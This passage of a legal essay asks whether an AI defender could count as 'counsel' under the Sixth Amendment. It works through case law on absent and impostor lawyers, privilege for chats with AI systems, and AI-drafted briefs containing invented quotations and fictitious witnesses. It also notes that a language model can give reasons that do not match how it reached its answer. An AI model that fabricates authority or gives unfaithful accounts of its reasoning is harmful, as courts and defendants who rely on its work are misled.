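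The European judges held that Italy had violated the right to free legal assistance, because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees assistance, not just the nomination of a lawyer. They did not require Artico to prove that a lawyer who did the work would have won. They accepted that a state is not responsible for every failure by an appointed lawyer, but Italian officials knew about this failure and did nothing. *Artico* does not bind American courts, but Stevens made a similar point in *Cronic*, quoting an older ruling that "mere formal appointment" is not enough.

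### Suing before anyone is convicted

Defendants in several states have tried to challenge whole defence systems before trial. Their main difficulty is that they cannot show that a lawyer changed the result of a trial that has not happened, so they have argued that they were denied counsel altogether.

In *Hurrell-Harring v. State of New York* (2010), twenty criminal defendants from five counties sued the state. Some said they had faced a judge without a lawyer and gone to jail because they could not pay bail. Others said their appointed lawyers missed hearings or would not talk to them. New York's highest court voted four to three to let the case go ahead. The majority reasoned that defendants should wait until after conviction to challenge the quality of a lawyer's work, but could sue earlier if they claimed to have had no lawyer in any real sense. The state settled in 2014, agreeing to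 pay for lawyers at first appearances and for lower caseloads in those counties.

Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a similar suit over underfunding in *Kuren v. Luzerne County* (2016), reasoning that *Gideon* guarantees a defence and not just the appointment of a lawyer. Other courts have been less receptive. In *Kennedy v. Carlson* (1996), the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected a chief public defender's challenge to his office's funding because he had not shown that any client had been harmed.

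The U.S. Justice Department proposed a more concrete test in a 2014 filing in the New York case. It suggested that courts find constructive denial when structural problems such as extreme workloads leave the usual signs of representation missing or badly compromised. The signs it named were timely and confidential talks with the client, appropriate investigation, and real testing of the prosecution's case. A court could use that list to examine an AI service before any client had been convicted.

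In *Betschart v. Oregon* (2024), defendants waited in jail without counsel because Oregon had too few lawyers willing to take appointments. A federal appeals court upheld an order requiring their release if the state did not provide counsel within seven days of their first appearance. Because these defendants had no lawyers at all, the court did not have to decide whether their representation was good enough.

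### How many hours a defence takes

Anyone who claims that a system is overloaded needs a measure of a reasonable load. The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023) estimated how much lawyer time each type of adult criminal case needs on average. It used a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's answers.

| Type of case | Hours per case |
|---|---|
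| Felony with possible life sentence without parole | 286 |
| Murder | 248 |
| Sex crime | 167 |
| Other high-severity felony | 99 |
| Mid-severity felony | 57 |
| Low-severity felony | 35 |
| Drink- or drug-driving, high severity | 33 |
| Drink- or drug-driving, low severity | 19 |
| High-severity misdemeanour | 22.3 |
| Low-severity misdemeanour | 13.8 |
| Probation or parole violation | 13.5 |

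A lawyer working 40 hours a week with no holidays has 2,080 hours a year, which under the new figures is enough for about 150 low-severity misdemeanours. In 1973, a national commission allowed 400 misdemeanours a year, or just over five hours each. A press release quoted by the ABA Journal linked the new figures to evidence from social media, mobile phones, surveillance cameras and body cameras, which somebody has to review.

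These figures are expert judgments about what good practice requires, and the panel did not measure how extra hours change verdicts. A defendant whose lawyer spent three hours on his case could not win under *Cronic* by citing the table. The figures are more useful in a suit against a whole system, where a large gap is evidence that lawyers cannot be doing the basic work. They would be a poor guide to an AI service. Software might take minutes to review a recording that takes a lawyer an afternoon, so a court would have to check whether the service had done the work.

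### A defender who refused cases

San Francisco's public defender, Mano Raju, has tried to prevent overload by turning clients away. Newsday (2026) reported that he began declining some new felony and misdemeanour cases in May 2025, blaming increased prosecutions and a staff shortage. Raju says active cases have risen 65 percent since 2019, from 5,039 to 8,335, according to the Daily Journal's *SF public defender faces contempt over refusal to take felony cases*. Judge Harry Dorfman concluded that the office had enough lawyers and in January 2026 ordered Raju to stop refusing cases. Raju kept refusing them, and in March the judge held him in contempt and fined him $26,000, or $1,000 for each of 26 violations.

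A state appeals court put the fine on hold in April (California Courts Newsroom, *Appeals court again blocks contempt sanction against SF public defender*, 2026). It heard arguments on 19 November 2026. Ruskin reported in *SF Public Defender Mano Raju Hits Appeals Court* (2026) that the fine was still on hold and a ruling was expected within 90 days.

The main dispute is over who decides whether a defender has room for another client. Raju's lawyer argued that judges should defer to the defender. Redmond (2026) describes a panel that doubted both sides in *Public defender has the right to refuse cases, Appeals Court is told*. One judge asked whether a court could look into why the office was unavailable, but also asked how a court could appoint a lawyer who was not ready to proceed. Robert Weisberg of Stanford called the refusal to take new cases "in a sense, a threat to go on strike" (KQED,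 *San Francisco Public Defender Found in Contempt After Refusing New Cases*, 2026).

If judges may second-guess a defender's capacity, a city that had bought its defenders AI software could argue that they now had time for more clients. A judge would then need some way to estimate how many hours the software saved.

### The county's AI defender

In the imagined county, one lawyer supervises the AI defender. If she had 3,000 cases a year, she could give each about 42 minutes. Suppose the AI advises a man to plead guilty, he goes to jail, and he later argues that he had no counsel.

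If the law does not count software as counsel and the supervising lawyer took no real part in the case, the defendant had no lawyer at a critical stage, and a court would presume harm. If software can be counsel, or if the supervisor's role is enough to make her the defendant's lawyer, he must argue constructive denial, meaning that his representation amounted to having no lawyer.

The defendant's best argument is that the supervisor was his lawyer in name only. She never spoke to him and may not have opened his file. Like the Alabama judge who appointed the whole bar, the county made no one in particular responsible for his defense. Burdine's lawyer, Cannon, was awake for part of the trial, while this supervisor knew nothing about the case. The *Burdine* majority quoted an earlier ruling that the prejudice test assumes a lawyer who is "present and conscious to exercise judgment", which is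 hard to say of her or of a computer program. The *Strickland* majority also justified presuming harm partly because some violations are easy to identify and easy for government to prevent. That reasoning applies to a county that assigns defendants to software, since it does so deliberately and can stop.

The county would answer that judges applying *Cronic* look at whether anyone tested the prosecution's case. Its AI read the police report, looked for an unlawful search and drafted a motion, none of which a sleeping lawyer can do. If it did those things badly, it resembled the drunk lawyer, whose client must prove prejudice. The county could also use Stevens's reasoning about cost. A sleeping lawyer leaves little evidence of what he missed, but software can record every question it asks and every draft it writes, so a court could examine its work fairly cheaply. That is a good point, but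 if no one contacted a witness, the record would not show what he would have said.

The county probably wins this argument if a lawyer who knows the case advises the defendant and stands beside him when he pleads, even if AI did most of the preparation. The defendant's position is much stronger if he got all his advice from the AI and no lawyer who had read his file was in court.

State courts would probably decide the question first, and *Van Patten* would make their answer hard to overturn in federal habeas proceedings. If a state's highest court accepted the AI defender, a federal habeas judge would need a Supreme Court decision clearly forbidding it, and none exists. The defendant would do better to ask the Supreme Court to review the state ruling directly, as Anthony Ray Hinton did.

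## Whether "counsel" can be a machine

A court would have to decide whether "counsel" in the Sixth Amendment must be a licensed person before asking how well an AI defender worked. Keith Swisher, in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, considers that question open and argues that a good enough AI might qualify. The closest rulings concern people who posed as lawyers, and most of those rulings went against prosecutors.

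### A capable impostor

In October 1970 police caught Paul Solina running from an overturned car after a bank robbery on Long Island. Three bank employees identified him, the sole of one of his shoes contained glass like the bank's, and spectacles found in the car had "Solina" on the earpiece. A jury convicted him, and he got 25 years. A decade later he read in a newspaper that his lawyer, Walter Coleman, had pleaded guilty to practising law without a licence. Coleman had a law degree and had handled roughly 2,000 labour disputes before arbitrators and mediators, but he had failed the New York bar examination twice and had never tried a case in court.

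The trial judge took testimony from Coleman, reviewed 14 mistakes alleged by Solina's new lawyer, and concluded that a licensed lawyer would have made no difference. On appeal, Judge Friendly (1983), in *Solina v. United States*, agreed that nothing in the record suggested otherwise, but ordered the conviction set aside anyway, "without enthusiasm". Supreme Court precedent, as he read it, treats the absence of counsel as an error that can never be harmless, and a man no state had admitted to practise was not counsel, however well he had performed.

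New York's highest court had done the same in 1979 for four defendants whose representative had not finished law school. Some had hired him, but courts had assigned him to others, which is closer to what a county would be doing if it used an AI defender.

In *United States v. Whitesel* (1976), a federal appeals court had inferred that counsel need not be attorneys, because a 1789 statute let parties use "counsel or attorneys at law". Friendly replied that the two terms came from England, where one branch of the legal profession argued in the higher courts and the other advised clients. He also pointed to a 1790 statute that promised defendants in capital cases "counsel learned in the law".

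Judges are more forgiving when a real lawyer has a problem with his licence. Friendly's rule of automatic reversal excluded lawyers who had let their dues lapse or forgotten to take an oath. In *United States v. Hoffman* (1984), the Ninth Circuit refused to reverse automatically when the defendant's lawyer was under suspension in Florida, although Judge Wallace started from the premise that counsel means an attorney admitted to practice. In *United States v. Novak* (1990), Judge Kearse's court did apply the automatic rule to a lawyer who had obtained a licence by fraud. Together, these decisions depend less on whether the person held a licence than on whether they ever met the requirements for one.

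The Supreme Court has touched on the point once, in *Wheat v. United States* (1988), where it wrote that someone outside the bar may not represent others in court "[r]egardless of his persuasive powers". The sentence is an aside, since the case concerned a licensed lawyer with a conflict of interest, but it accurately describes how American courts work.

### Which of these reasons apply to software

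Friendly's most practical worry was that Coleman was committing a crime and so had a reason to hold back, since a vigorous defence might have led the prosecutor or judge to look into his background. That worry doesn't apply to software that a county provides openly. Defendants who use it also know what they are getting, and Friendly limited his ruling to defendants who did not.

Licensing also checks a lawyer's ability and character before anyone relies on them. That purpose applies to AI, though the usual check would not work well. Swisher notes that OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored in the ninetieth percentile on a simulated bar examination. Examiners test a sample of a person's skills and assume that someone who passes can also do related things, such as notice that a client is frightened or confused. They have less reason to assume this about software. Swisher would replace the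 examination with large numbers of simulated clients and continuing audits, which seems a better way to judge whether a system is fit to practise.

The historical argument could support either answer. The phrase "learned in the law" separated trained advocates from untrained ones, and nobody in 1790 was thinking about machines. A judge could call a capable AI learned based on the phrase's purpose, but not based on what readers pictured at the time.

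Friendly's rule about harmless error would apply fully to AI. Once a court held that the AI was not counsel, the county's evidence about the AI's quality would be irrelevant, just as Coleman's competent performance was.

The imagined county has a licensed lawyer who, on paper, supervises thousands of cases. The defendant in the Second Circuit's *Elfgeeh v. United States* complained of a similar arrangement, with a person in place of the machine. His attorney of record was a licensed lawyer named Hancock, but the defendant said another man, Pugach, had really acted as his lawyer before trial. In 2010 the trial court refused to apply the *Solina* rule because Hancock had been admitted to practice. That reasoning would help the county, but it is one trial judge's view, and the defendant appealed.

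### Loyalty and independence from the state

Clients have always needed loyalty from their lawyers as well as skill. A public defender has to be loyal to her client even though the government that employs her is prosecuting him.

The main case on that position is *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981). Russell Dodson sued a public defender in Iowa for asking to withdraw from his appeal, which she thought was frivolous. He sued under a federal civil rights statute that applies only to people acting for the state. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that a defender doing a lawyer's ordinary work for a client is not acting for the state, even though the county pays her. She must use her judgment on the client's behalf, and the state must respect her independence.

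A county that buys an AI defender could control how it reasons, which it cannot do with a human lawyer. In Swisher's examples, the state might cut off the AI's access to certain databases, give itself access to what clients say, or choose a weaker system to save money. It might also forbid the AI to act against the state at all, which would be easy to spot. A less obvious restriction would be a strict rule against misrepresenting anything to a court, which sounds ethical but could stop the AI from presenting its client's case in the best light, as human defenders do every day.

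A human defender can refuse an improper instruction. San Francisco's public defender, Mano Raju, kept turning away cases after a judge ordered him to stop. Software that a county uses for defense lacks that independence unless someone outside the county's control configures it, perhaps a public defender's office with its own budget and technical staff. A county that kept control might also invite civil rights suits. Dodson's suit failed because his defender did not take orders from the state, but a client represented by a county-controlled AI could argue that the government directed his defense.

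Conflicts of interest are a separate problem. Suppose police find a gun in a car with two men in it, and each tells the county's AI that it belonged to the other. A human lawyer could not represent both. Swisher suggests that software might, if engineers partition it so that nothing one client says can affect the other's case. No human lawyer can partition his own memory, so AI could do better than a person here. Someone would have to prove that the partition worked, though, and Swisher concedes that clients may be hard to reassure when nobody can fully see how the system reaches its answers.

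### Who can read what a defendant tells an AI

Attorney-client privilege lets a defendant speak freely to a lawyer, because courts can't force either of them to reveal their confidential conversations about legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that the privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with an AI system. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question.

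Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target, Heppner used Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers had not told him to do this. FBI agents seized about 31 of the documents when they searched his home.

Rakoff gave three reasons for denying the privilege:

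1. Claude is not an attorney, and privilege requires a "trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined.
2. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' data and to disclose the data to others, including regulators.
3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which said that it could not give any. Rakoff thought this point was closer.

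He also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, because Heppner had not prepared the documents at his lawyers' direction.

Other judges have since protected AI conversations as work product. The law firm Crowell (2026) tracks rulings on this question, and *Heppner* is the only criminal case on its list. Another firm, Jones Walker, reported the two rulings from June.

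| Case and date in 2026 | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court in New York, 17 February | A criminal defendant with lawyers | No protection |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, 30 March | A party without a lawyer | Work-product protection can apply, but the party had to name the AI tool |
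| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | A party with a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York trial court, 4 June | A civil litigant | Judge blocked a subpoena for the whole ChatGPT account |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, federal court in Florida, 21 October | A civil defendant | No blanket protection; the party must justify each document |

The Texas judge expressly disagreed with Rakoff. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, explains that the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", so it didn't matter that no lawyer had been involved.

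These later rulings protect a litigant's own preparation for a case, much as they would protect his notes, but they don't make an AI anyone's lawyer. Work-product protection is also weaker than privilege, since an opponent who badly needs the material can sometimes get it.

Suppose a client tells the county's AI defender that he was at the fight but someone else threw the punch. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a prosecutor might get the recording if no lawyer was involved. But Rakoff said that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, whose conversations with the client are privileged. So the county would be safer if the supervising lawyer told each client to use the system and the contract barred the vendor from training on the conversations or sharing them. A human lawyer would then be directing the work again, at least formally.

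A state could also extend the privilege itself. Arizona did this for its legal paraprofessionals, who are licensed to do some legal work without being lawyers, and Swisher cites it as a precedent. But federal criminal courts apply federal privilege law, so a state's rule would not settle the matter there.

### Advice, and someone to hold responsible

Consultation may be the duty AI can meet most easily. According to Swisher, poor communication is among the most common complaints about lawyers. An AI could answer at any hour, in the client's language, and keep a record of what it said.

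Some people would still object that only a human being should advise another about prison. Swisher considers two reasons for this objection. The first is a theory that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, but he thinks one could meet that demand by making AI systems, or their makers, liable to punishment. He finds a better reason in the fact that criminal courts inflict pain, because someone who has never suffered may not understand what he is advising a client to accept. He speculates that engineers might one day give an AI something like the capacity to suffer.

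A court probably wouldn't turn this argument into a constitutional rule. Judges don't test human lawyers for empathy, and the Supreme Court has not said whether a lawyer on a speakerphone is present enough, a question it avoided in *Van Patten*. The argument is stronger as a reason to offer people a human to talk to.

When a lawyer fails a client, the state can suspend or disbar the lawyer, and the client can try to sue. Swisher describes a lawyer whose unlicensed manager meets and advises the clients. The lawyer visits the office twice a week and signs whatever the manager has prepared. A state bar would almost certainly discipline the lawyer and stop the manager. Swisher expects regulators to tolerate the same arrangement when the manager is an AI, and he thinks it would be a mistake to discipline only the lawyer, who did little of the work. He would let regulators suspend the AI, restrict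 the cases it may take, or order changes to its data and code. He would also require insurance or a compensation fund for its clients.

Suspension is harder to arrange than the money, because if a county relied on one system, a regulator who switched it off would immediately leave thousands of people without a defender. Regulators might then hesitate to act, even on a serious fault.

### Practising law without a licence

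State laws against the unauthorised practice of law would apply to an AI defender before any constitutional case reached a judge. These laws can apply even to services that use licensed lawyers. In 2021 the Florida Supreme Court shut down a company that contracted with such lawyers to defend drivers against traffic tickets.

In early 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have its AI help a defendant fight a traffic ticket in court. It dropped the plan after what its founder described as threats of prison from state bar prosecutors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human one. The FTC's final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The order applies to advertising, not to who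 may practise law.

The insurer Nippon Life has brought a more direct challenge by suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, a woman named Dela Torre had settled a dispute with Nippon, then uploaded her lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT replied that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to help prepare 21 motions in an attempt to reopen the case. Nippon's claims include unlicensed practice of law, and it wants $10.3 million. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. That is a natural defence for a company selling a general chatbot. If the county's supplier said the same about its product, a defendant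 could quote it as evidence that he had no counsel.

*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that New York Senate bill S7263, which would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, was advancing when Nippon brought its case. A state legislature could instead authorise an AI defender. That would remove the problem of unlicensed practice, but a state statute cannot decide what "counsel" means in the federal Constitution.

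### The argument that AI could be enough

Swisher begins by comparing two imaginary lawyers. One can recall 10,000 cases and predicts sentences correctly 61 percent of the time. The other can recall three million, is right 95 percent of the time, has no biases of her own, and has unlimited hours for each client. Anyone would choose the second, and Swisher then reveals that she is an AI. No such AI existed when he wrote in 2023, but he assumes for the sake of argument that one will within a century.

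He thinks the Sixth Amendment drafters' use of the word "counsel" proves little, because they never considered a non-human advocate. Poor defendants have no right to a particular lawyer, or to a "meaningful relationship" with the one they get, and human lawyers already use AI without objection. So if an AI were at least as effective as a human lawyer, a poor defendant might have no right to insist on a person. If the Supreme Court did require human counsel, an AI might be built with whatever human traits matter. And if a state licensed the AI, most of the difficulty would disappear, because courts have generally accepted any licensed attorney as counsel, however inexperienced. He presents the argument as preliminary and concludes only that the question is open.

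The step about relationships rests on *Morris v. Slappy* (1983), which supports less than Swisher needs. Joseph Slappy's public defender in San Francisco had emergency surgery shortly before trial. An experienced colleague took over and told the judge he was ready, but Slappy wanted to wait for the first lawyer. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a lawyer with whom he had a particular rapport. Under that ruling, a defendant can't pick among lawyers, but because Slappy had a prepared, licensed human lawyer throughout, the Court did not decide whether assigned counsel has to be a human lawyer.

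It also applies only to people who cannot pay. Under *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez* (2006), a defendant who is wrongly denied the lawyer he hired gets a new trial without having to show harm. So a defendant with money could always insist on a human lawyer, while one without might have to take the AI. Courts might tolerate that difference under *Ross v. Moffitt*, though that case did not concern a trial.

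Swisher himself says that lawyers' existing use of AI only weakly supports counting a machine as "counsel", since those lawyers stay in control of the work. Building human traits into an AI is weaker support still, because a court that required a human being would probably not accept software with human traits, and judges have no way to test software for consciousness.

Licensing is his best answer to *Solina*. If Friendly's objection was that no state had found Coleman fit to practise, a state could meet it by examining an AI and finding it fit. But in *Novak* a licence did not help when its holder had never met the requirements for it. A state that licensed an AI defender after serious testing would have a respectable argument, while licensing one to save money, with no real examination, would be closer to the "mere formal appointment" that *Cronic* ruled out.

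The rest of Swisher's argument depends on his assumption that the AI is at least as good as a human lawyer. AI has improved much faster than a century-long timetable would suggest, so the assumption is less far-fetched than it was in 2023. But equal legal skill would not be enough. An AI with more legal knowledge than any defender in the state could still send its clients' confidences to the prosecutor if the county had set it up that way. Swisher accepts this, and says that an AI that could not meet the profession's ethical standards should remain a tool under a lawyer's supervision. *Solina* also makes it harder to rely on the assumption, because the judges there were satisfied that the impostor had done a competent job.

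He describes the constitutional stakes as "high but somewhat narrow", because they mostly affect people who face jail and cannot afford a lawyer. That category is legally narrow, but it includes a large share of the people American states prosecute for serious crimes.

### Choosing an AI and being given one

In *Faretta v. California* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot force a lawyer on a defendant who knowingly and voluntarily declines one. Anthony Faretta had asked to defend himself partly because he thought the public defender's office had too many cases. Swisher reasons that if defendants may go without any help, they should be free to choose an AI, since "[s]ome learned assistance is better than none".

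That argument is persuasive when a defendant has properly waived counsel. He is his own lawyer and the AI is his tool. He can use it to research the law and draft his motions. Under the rule in *Wheat*, it could not speak for him in court, and the judge would decide whether he could consult it during the trial. If the defence goes badly, he can't later claim ineffective assistance of counsel. He might have a better claim than Heppner to keep his AI conversations private, because he is preparing his case as a lawyer would, as the plaintiff in *Warner* was.

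None of this helps a county that assigns a defendant an AI. Friendly treated defendants as having waived the right to a licensed representative if they knew theirs had no licence, but those defendants had accepted him. A defendant who learns at his first hearing that the county has assigned him an AI knows what is representing him but has not agreed to it.

The county could offer every defendant a choice between a human lawyer and the AI instead of assigning the AI. A judge would have to explain what a defendant would give up by choosing the AI, and a human lawyer would have to be available, unlike in *Betschart*, where none was. If the AI could start today and the lawyer in six weeks, a jailed defendant would have a strong reason to choose the AI, and a court might not consider that choice voluntary.

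## Applying the effective-assistance test to AI

If a judge accepted the county's AI defender as counsel, or thought its supervising lawyer was enough, a convicted client could still argue that his defense was inadequate. He would normally have to meet the *Strickland* test by proving both deficient performance and prejudice. The closest rulings concern human lawyers who used AI and failed to catch its mistakes.

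### A closing argument with the wrong song

In April 2023 a federal jury in Washington convicted Prakazrel Michel, a member of the hip-hop group the Fugees, on ten counts involving illegal campaign donations, witness tampering and undisclosed lobbying for foreign interests. His new lawyers asked for a retrial, partly because his trial lawyer, David Kenner, had used a prototype AI program from the company EyeLevel to write part of the closing argument.

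The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fugees Rapper Pras Michel Not Entitled to New Trial* reprints what the program produced. Kenner's team had asked it for an emotionally compelling closing with lyrics from Michel's hit "Ghetto Supastar". The draft included a line from a Puff Daddy song without naming the artist, and Kenner told the jury that the line came from the Fugees. Bloomberg Law's *Rapper Pras Michel's Ex-Lawyer Defends AI Use in Criminal Trial* reports that he later testified, "I messed up." A colleague testified that the AI had supplied only a few minutes of the roughly three-hour closing.

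In *United States v. Michel* (2024), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied Michel a new trial. She found that the AI passage contained general appeals for sympathy and a lyric, and nothing about the evidence. Michel could not show a reasonable probability that crediting the right musician would have changed the verdict. Prosecutors had called 19 witnesses, and Michel's own testimony had mostly supported their case or left it unchallenged. The lack of prejudice defeated the claim, so she did not have to decide whether Kenner's use of the program was deficient.

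Michel's lawyers also claimed that the AI had caused the closing argument to confuse separate schemes and misstate what prosecutors had to prove. The judge attributed only one passage to the AI and considered the other complaints separately. *Michel* is therefore weak authority on what happens when AI gets the law wrong.

The lawyers also alleged a conflict of interest, which could have spared Michel from proving prejudice. They said Kenner had used the trial to promote a product he had a financial stake in. Kenner and his colleague owned a company that EyeLevel's press release called a partner, but the judge found that neither man had a financial interest in EyeLevel. A lawyer who owned shares in the AI he used would be in a worse position. A county might be too, if its supplier earned a flat fee per case and made more money when clients pleaded guilty quickly.

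When Michel first asked for a new trial, a comment in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fugees Rapper Pras Michel Claims His Defense Lawyer Ineffectively Used AI Program* argued that drafting an argument with AI is ineffective assistance only if the argument is still incompetent after the lawyer has edited it. That is a sensible rule for AI as a tool, but an AI defender working alone has no lawyer to edit its drafts.

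### Invented quotations

John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky and appealed his sentence, arguing that he had not been a leader in drug trafficking. His appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years and had never been disciplined. Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI program from the legal research service Westlaw, and then spent six hours working on the draft it produced.

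In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges became suspicious of a brief by Farris's lawyer, Howe, because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief contained three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited, and it claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline, replaced him and ordered new briefs. They did not rule on Farris's appeal or on whether Howe had been constitutionally ineffective.

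In *State v. Coleman* (2026), an Ohio Court of Appeals case, the AI errors were in a filing that accused a lawyer of ineffectiveness. Malikhi Coleman had lost an appeal against a murder conviction. His new lawyer, William Norman, asked the court to reopen the appeal, arguing that the previous lawyer should have challenged the prosecutor's closing argument. Norman's paralegal had given case materials to ChatGPT, which invented inflammatory remarks by the prosecutor, and one citation led to the court reporter's signature page.

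The court refused to reopen the appeal, and Norman asked the Ohio Supreme Court to review that decision but did not tell it that the quotations were false. Two months after a hearing on his conduct, he filed a motion in another court with ChatGPT's offer to draft the next section still in the text. In March 2026 the appeals court imposed a $2,000 penalty, which Norman had already paid in a settlement with prosecutors. It also reported him to the disciplinary authorities, removed him from the case and gave Coleman 90 days to file a new application.

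According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, New Mexico's highest court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt in September 2026 over a brief that included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Aarons had used ChatGPT to summarise a murder trial for his client's appeal. A public defender took over the appeal, which was still pending.

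### Why judges mostly used discipline

Judges can discipline a lawyer as soon as they notice a false quotation, without deciding whether it changed the result. Only the client can bring a *Strickland* claim, and the lawyer who made the mistake is unlikely to accuse himself. These lawyers had also misled the judges, and the duty of candour exists largely to protect courts.

Timing also mattered because Farris and the New Mexico defendant still had appeals pending, so new lawyers could file new briefs before either defendant lost because of the old ones. Because the courts acted early, there was little prejudice to prove. Coleman had already lost, and the Ohio judges called him the direct victim of Norman's incompetence. But he probably had no federal right to a lawyer for that application, since the right generally ends with the first appeal. Without that right, he could not claim that Norman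 had been constitutionally ineffective.

Discipline works much less well for a lawyer's omissions. Anyone with the trial transcript can check a quotation, but an unfiled motion leaves no false statement to find. In *Navigating the Ethical Edge*, the president of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers warns that a lawyer who doesn't understand an AI tool may, "worst of all", miss critical issues.

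In the imagined county, a court could discipline the supervising lawyer. Howe got into trouble partly for leaving the checking to staff, and she has about 42 minutes for each case. But punishing her would not correct the software or determine whether a client's conviction stands, which a court would decide under *Strickland*.

### Whose professional norms

Suppose a man convicted of assault says his AI defender did poor work. The judge needs a comparator, meaning the service to measure the AI against.

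Other AI systems would be a poor standard of comparison. If most products on the market missed the same defence, missing it would become normal, and suppliers would in effect set the constitutional minimum. A county's overloaded human defenders would also be a poor standard, because the county could then use its past neglect to justify its software.

A competent human defender is the benchmark that best fits existing law. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Farris* that the duties of competence and candour apply whatever tools a lawyer uses. If a county could lower the standard by buying an AI system, it would have a reason to buy a weak one.

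Courts excuse some omissions by human lawyers because of human limits. If police recorded 40 hours of video, a defender with a trial next week may reasonably watch only part of it. That excuse doesn't apply to software that can process all of it overnight. But software can't send an investigator to find a neighbour who saw the fight, as a competent lawyer might. The county should not be able to excuse that omission by citing the limits of a product it chose. Under *Strickland*, judges must consider all the circumstances, so they can expect more where software is faster than a person, but it would be odd for them to use the same phrase to expect less where software is weaker.

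Judges would still apply the norms that prevailed when the work was done. If the supplier released a better version a year later that immediately found the missing defence, that alone would not prove that the old version's work was deficient.

### When an output counts as a strategy

Courts defer heavily to a human lawyer's strategic choices if the lawyer investigated properly first. The county would argue that its AI also reviewed the evidence and chose a course, for example by recommending a guilty plea instead of a motion to exclude evidence.

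*Harrington v. Richter* helps the county because what the lawyer had actually been thinking did not matter in that case. Under that approach, a judge can ask whether a competent lawyer might have made the same recommendation on the same facts, without deciding whether software can have a strategy.

The AI's records could defeat that argument, since even under *Richter* judges may not credit a strategy that the evidence contradicts. If the log shows that the AI never opened the search warrant, nobody can plausibly claim that it considered challenging the warrant and decided against it. The log is more reliable evidence than the AI's written explanation, because a language model can give reasons that don't match how it arrived at its answer.

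Deference should also depend on whether the choice was based on the client's case. Suppose the county configures the AI not to file suppression motions, which ask a judge to exclude illegally obtained evidence, when the likely sentence is under 30 days. That rule saves the prosecutor and the court time, but it ignores the facts of the client's case. The *Strickland* majority wanted to protect case-by-case judgment, and a blanket rule leaves no room for it. The majority also feared discouraging lawyers from taking appointed cases, but that concern does not apply to software.

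Some AI outputs are plainly legal mistakes, not strategy. If an AI tells a client that a conviction cannot lead to deportation when it can, a judge should treat that mistake as if a lawyer had made it.

The harder case is an AI that gives different advice about the same file on different runs. Suppose it recommends a guilty plea in 55 of 100 runs and a trial in the other 45. If both courses were reasonable, the client's ineffective-assistance claim probably fails, as it would if two competent lawyers had disagreed. But the AI should have told him that the decision was close, because he is the one who decides whether to plead guilty.

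### Running the case again

An expert could load the version of the software the county used, correct the error, and compare the results. A human lawyer can't be tested this way because nobody can restore his state of mind before the trial. The software comparison usually shows something other than prejudice, even though it seems to test for it directly.

Suppose police found a knife in a man's flat the day after their search warrant expired. The AI defending him misread the date on the scanned warrant and never challenged the search. An expert runs the original file 100 times, and the AI drafts a suppression motion in four of those runs. When the expert corrects the date and repeats the test, the AI drafts the motion in 97 runs.

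The comparison is good evidence that the misread date caused the omission, but it does not show that the motion would have succeeded or that the man would have escaped conviction without the knife. In *Kimmelman v. Morrison* (1986), where a lawyer had failed to seek exclusion of evidence in time, the Supreme Court required the defendant to show that his objection to the search was valid and that there was a reasonable probability of a different verdict without the evidence. If two witnesses saw the man use the knife, he may lose however well the rerun explains the omission. If the prosecution's case rested entirely on the knife, he could probably show prejudice without a rerun.

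A rerun is more useful when the error affected advice. Suppose the AI wrongly told a client that the evidence could not support the charge, and he rejected a plea offer of six months and was sentenced to two years. When the AI is rerun with its legal error corrected, it advises him to accept the offer in 95 of 100 runs. That is better evidence of what competent advice would have been than most defendants can produce. But reruns can't settle the other questions under *Lafler v. Cooper*, such as whether he would have taken the advice and whether the prosecutor or judge would have blocked the deal.

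Some errors are also difficult to remove. An expert can correct a misread date, but if the model fails to recognise a certain kind of illegal search, the file contains nothing to fix. The expert could tell the AI to look for illegal searches and run it again, but that gives away the answer. Judges try not to use hindsight when they evaluate a human lawyer, and that prompt would introduce hindsight into the test.

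The defendant would also need the version of the model used in the case, its settings and any legal database it searched. Suppliers regularly retire old models, and a prisoner without a lawyer has little chance of getting a court to order access. A county that wanted its AI's work to be reviewable would have to require the supplier to preserve all of this from the start.

Even without correction, repeated runs can show whether the AI made an occasional slip or has a defect that probably affected other clients. In the warrant example, the AI missed the motion in 96 of 100 runs on the original file, so other clients with similar scans may have lost the same defence.

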